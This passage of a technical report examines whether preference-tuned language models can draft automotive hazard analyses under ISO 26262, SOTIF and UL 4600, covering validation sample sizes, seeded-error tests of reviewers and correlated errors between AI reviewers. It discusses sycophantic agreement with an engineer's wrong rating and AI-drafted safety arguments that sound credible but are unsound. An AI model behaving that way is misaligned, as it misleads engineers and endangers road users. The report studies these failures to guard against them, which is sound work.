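Developing the model to a safety standard has a similar problem, because the software rules in Part 6 of ISO 26262 do not suit neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 has suitable rules for datasets, and a supplier could follow them voluntarily. The supplier would then have to write dataset requirements for a very large collection of text gathered for other purposes, and trace them to the task of analysing hazards. Writing and tracing dataset requirements seems feasible for a small model trained for one task, but not for a general assistant.

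The method does work for the program around the model. NVIDIA's division into phases shows how a carmaker could use conventional rules to develop the parts that fetch the item definition, fill in the template and check the references. The phase in which the model chooses hazardous events and ratings would remain unqualified.

### Validation without a complete specification

Validation is the most promising of the four methods because it tests the tool's output and doesn't need access to the supplier's process. Validas illustrates it with a program that calculates a network's accuracy. The correct result follows from a formula, so testers can work out every kind of case in advance, including the case where all counts are zero. A HARA has no such formula, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying and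 validating AI.

Experts can partly replace the missing specification by rating a set of hazardous events. The carmaker could then measure how often the model dangerously under-rates an event, meaning that it marks the event QM when the experts gave it an ASIL. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1% of the events that experts gave an ASIL, the carmaker would need to test the model on 299 of them and find no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

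A test that allows no errors would also reject many good models. The table shows larger tests that allow a few errors, and how often each would pass a model whose true error rate is only 0.25%. The expert time is calculated by assuming that two experts each spend 15 minutes on every event, and that a third spends half an hour on the 10% of events where the first two disagree.

| Dangerous errors allowed | Events needed | Chance that the good model passes | Expert time |
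|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 47% | 164 hours |
| 2 | 628 | 79% | 345 hours |
| 5 | 1,049 | 95% | 577 hours |

These events must all be ones that need an ASIL. If half of a carmaker's hazardous events are rated QM, meaning they need no ASIL, its experts have to rate about twice as many events to find enough. To show the same limit separately for ASIL A, B, C and D, the carmaker would need four sets of events, one for each level.

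The models that Wu and colleagues tested on the industrial SAFARI cases are far from passing. At their average false-QM rates, a model would make about 45 dangerous errors in 299 events, or about 123 when it writes out its reasoning. Newer models may do much better, but SAFARI could not show that they are good enough for the braking function, because it contains no ASIL D events.

Disagreement among experts also limits the test. If a carmaker's experts disagreed on 10% of 1,049 events, roughly as often as the SAFARI reviewers did, a third expert would have to settle about 105 cases. The model can make only five dangerous errors, so a few of the third expert's decisions could determine whether it passes.

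The carmaker should also repeat the test with a leading remark in the prompt, to check for sycophancy. This takes little extra work because the expert ratings stay the same.

Omitted hazardous events are much harder to test for than wrong ratings, because the experts' list may be incomplete. The events in one HARA are also related, so one error about the braking function may cause a model to omit several at once. Three hundred events from ten HARAs therefore provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

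### Repeating the test for each version

Each new version of a model needs to be tested again. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, says that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based, requires companies to qualify each new version of a software tool but lets them reuse evidence from an earlier one. With a new compiler, engineers can read a list of changes and concentrate on those. Retraining a language model can change any of its answers, so only the evidence for the surrounding program is easy to reuse.

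Running the new version on the old events takes little work, because a program can compare the ratings. But the result means less if engineers have used those events to improve their prompts or if the supplier has trained on them. A new set of 1,049 events every three months would take the experts about 2,300 hours a year, which is more than one engineer working full time. Replacing only a fifth of the events each time would take about 460 hours a year, but most of the test would still be old events.

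In an older presentation, Validas notes that a company pays to qualify a tool once per version but pays to check its output every time it uses the tool. If an independent human HARA takes 80 hours, a 577-hour validation saves time only when the carmaker completes at least eight HARAs with the same version. Even then, the validation covers the ratings but not the missing events. For most carmakers, a full human analysis would be cheaper and provide better evidence.

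### An argument inside a UL 4600 safety case

UL 4600 does not restrict developers to Clause 11's methods, so a company that puts the detector into a driverless taxi could instead claim that no error in the model's draft has left any of the taxi's hazards untreated. It could support this claim with a hazard list that people write separately, measurements of what reviewers catch, and a record of the hazards that engineers find later.

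That record could provide a safety performance indicator. For example, the company might set a limit of two on the hazardous events that engineers find missing from a HARA after its approval. Finding a third would show that the claim about the drafting process is false, before the missing event causes a crash. However, the indicator counts only hazards that somebody notices, so it could also stay low because nobody is looking for them.

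One assessor could accept such an argument today and another could reject it, since UL 4600 sets no limit for errors in drafts. The company should also keep the model from writing the argument about its own reliability. LHP warns that AI-drafted parts of a safety case tend to reflect what safety arguments usually look like rather than the reasons behind a particular design, which produces a "credible-sounding but unsound" argument. Preference tuning could make this problem worse.

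### Applying SOTIF concepts to the tool

ISO 21448 covers vehicle functions, so a carmaker cannot use it to approve a drafting tool. But its concepts describe a language model's mistakes better than the word "malfunction" in Clause 11. A model that agrees with an engineer's wrong controllability rating may be behaving as its training shaped it to.

In SOTIF terms, the tendency to agree is a functional insufficiency, the engineer's remark in the prompt is the triggering condition, and the wrong rating is the output insufficiency. The carmaker could list other triggering conditions, such as an item definition without speeds, an unusual road user or a stored user profile. It could then test each one and change the tool, for instance by removing the team's opinions from the prompt.

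The comparison is less useful for deciding when the model is good enough. The GAMAB principle would require the model to be at least as good as the human process it replaces, but few carmakers know how many hazardous events their workshops miss. Unknown triggering conditions are also harder to find than for a vehicle, because a test fleet can drive millions of kilometres, while a carmaker may produce only a few dozen HARAs a year. The SOTIF approach can therefore produce a good test plan but not a sound estimate of the remaining risk.

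### Narrower uses

A carmaker can avoid much of this difficulty by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, calculate the ASIL from the three ratings. Engineers can test that program on all 80 combinations, including those with a zero rating. This removes errors in the calculation, but it does not correct a wrong rating.

The carmaker can also pin the model, which means using one fixed version. This is easiest with a model whose weights it can download and store, because a supplier may withdraw an online version. Pinning keeps an earlier validation useful and lets the carmaker build up a record of use, but the carmaker must either forgo improvements in newer models or test again. LHP recommends treating each model update as a change to the tool, and recording the prompt, model version, inputs, output and human reviewer for every draft.

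The most important restriction is that engineers finish their list and ratings before they see the model's answers. The model may then add events or flag ratings that seem too low, but it may not remove an event or lower a rating. A wrong answer from the model therefore cannot by itself remove a safety goal that the engineers set.

This use resembles NVIDIA's reviewer, and TI2 with TD1 would be a reasonable rating. A carmaker could argue for TI1 if it doesn't treat the model's failure to flag a problem as evidence that there is none. TI2 is the safer choice, because engineers who know that the model will check their work may do it less carefully. Extra caution from the model can also reduce safety. If a needlessly high ASIL for unwanted braking leads designers to require more confirmation from the radar, the car may fail to brake for pedestrians more often.

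Tetteh and colleagues would have the model give a confidence level for each hazard and never present an analysis as ready for certification. The second requirement has no downside, but showing confidence levels is riskier because reviewers may skip the entries marked as certain. Engineers should therefore see those levels only after they have recorded their own view.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

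A carmaker that still wants the model to write the first draft needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this by planting errors in some drafts without telling the reviewers where they are. For example, it could change a controllability rating from C3 to C1 or delete a hazardous event.

Suppose the reviewers find 32 of 40 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 24 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the drafts contained about 30 real errors (24 ÷ 0.8), and about six remain. The sample is small, so the true catch rate could be from about 64% to 91%, which would leave between two and 13 real errors.

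The planted errors must resemble the model's own mistakes. A misspelt rating is easy to spot and would make the reviewers look too good, while a wrong rating with a fluent justification would be a fairer test. The carmaker could take examples from earlier drafts in which engineers found real errors. It also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before release.

If reviewers found all 29 planted errors, the carmaker could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. This would support TD1 much better than a statement that qualified engineers review every draft. Reviewers may be more alert when they expect planted errors, so the carmaker should keep planting them in ordinary work, not only during a trial.

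### Can AI review provide independence?

In the long term, NVIDIA plans for AI reviewers to check AI-generated documents, with people overseeing both. But the grades of independence in Part 2 of ISO 26262 describe people and organisations. A second model, even one from a different supplier, cannot take responsibility for releasing a car. AI review therefore cannot replace the independent human reviewer, though it might give that reviewer more evidence.

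The value of that evidence depends on whether the models make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence. The reviewing model may work without the conversation that produced the draft, without memory of an earlier review, without a subordinate role, or with different weights from the model that wrote the draft. Song tested reviews of 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors.

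Two separate reviews by the model that had written the documents found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, or about 85 errors instead of 64. This is a useful improvement, but the mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models. Song also could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

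Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that strong models share many of their errors. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert a group of *n* judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

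effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If a drafting model and a reviewing model each got 8% of ratings wrong, both would be wrong on about six of every 1,000 ratings with independent errors, and on about 48 with a correlation of 0.56.

Using models from different developers may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

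When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group became more independent, with the effective number of judges rising from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Greater independence is therefore not enough if the added reviewers are poor.

Preference tuning does not seem to explain the shared errors by itself. Hossain and colleagues compared small judge models before and after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. These models were much smaller than those a carmaker would probably use, so the experiment does not rule out an effect in larger ones.

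Some evidence favours AI reviewers. Wu and colleagues compared how a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 scored hazard descriptions written by other Qwen models. The two judges agreed with the human experts almost equally well, with correlations that differed by at most 0.027. This suggests that a judge need not favour its own model family when it can compare answers with an expert's, but a reviewer of a new HARA has no expert answer to use.

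The instructions given to an AI reviewer also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 planted errors. The models found only a small fraction under ordinary instructions, and roughly twice as many when a single sentence told them to verify the content. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a carmaker should therefore test it with the carmaker's own prompts and planted errors.

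LHP expects assessors to reject a closed loop in which AI-generated tests verify AI-generated code. The same objection applies to a model that approves another model's HARA.

### What each regime can accept

A carmaker can use a preference-tuned model today if people do the complete analysis and the model only adds to it. None of the standards provides a workable way to rely on the model's draft in place of that analysis. Part of this could still change in the third edition of ISO 26262, because voting on the draft of Part 8 runs until early January 2027 (ISO, 2026). The repairs in the table are possible changes that the committees have not announced.

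| Regime | What it can accept today | What breaks | Change that would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, tool confidence | A model that adds to a finished human analysis, at TCL1 | A model whose draft people rely on is TCL3, and none of the four qualification methods fully works | Cover wrong answers as well as malfunctions, require measured catch rates for TD1 and define what to retest for a new model version |
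| ISO 26262, independent review | AI findings as extra material for a human reviewer | The grades of independence describe people, and models share errors | State that AI review does not count towards independence, and have reviewers record their judgement before they see it |
| ISO 21448 | No formal approval of tools, but useful concepts for planning tests | The standard covers vehicle functions, and carmakers produce too few HARAs to find rare triggering conditions | Add equivalent rules for tools that work as designed but not well enough, and pool error records across companies |
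| ISO/PAS 8800 | The learned detector and the conventional tools that build it | The document gives no specific guidance on tools that use AI methods | Add such guidance, and extend the dataset rules to raters and their instructions |
| UL 4600 | A drafting model whose risks the safety case addresses to the assessor's satisfaction | A persuasive argument can hide errors, and assessors may set different limits | Add prompts about AI-written evidence, and require seeded errors and an outside assessor |
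| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440 | Narrow tasks for which engineers can identify adequate additional methods | Drafting a full HARA is close to Class III, for which the report knows no adequate methods | Set requirements for AI used only in development, and link the usage levels to tool confidence levels |
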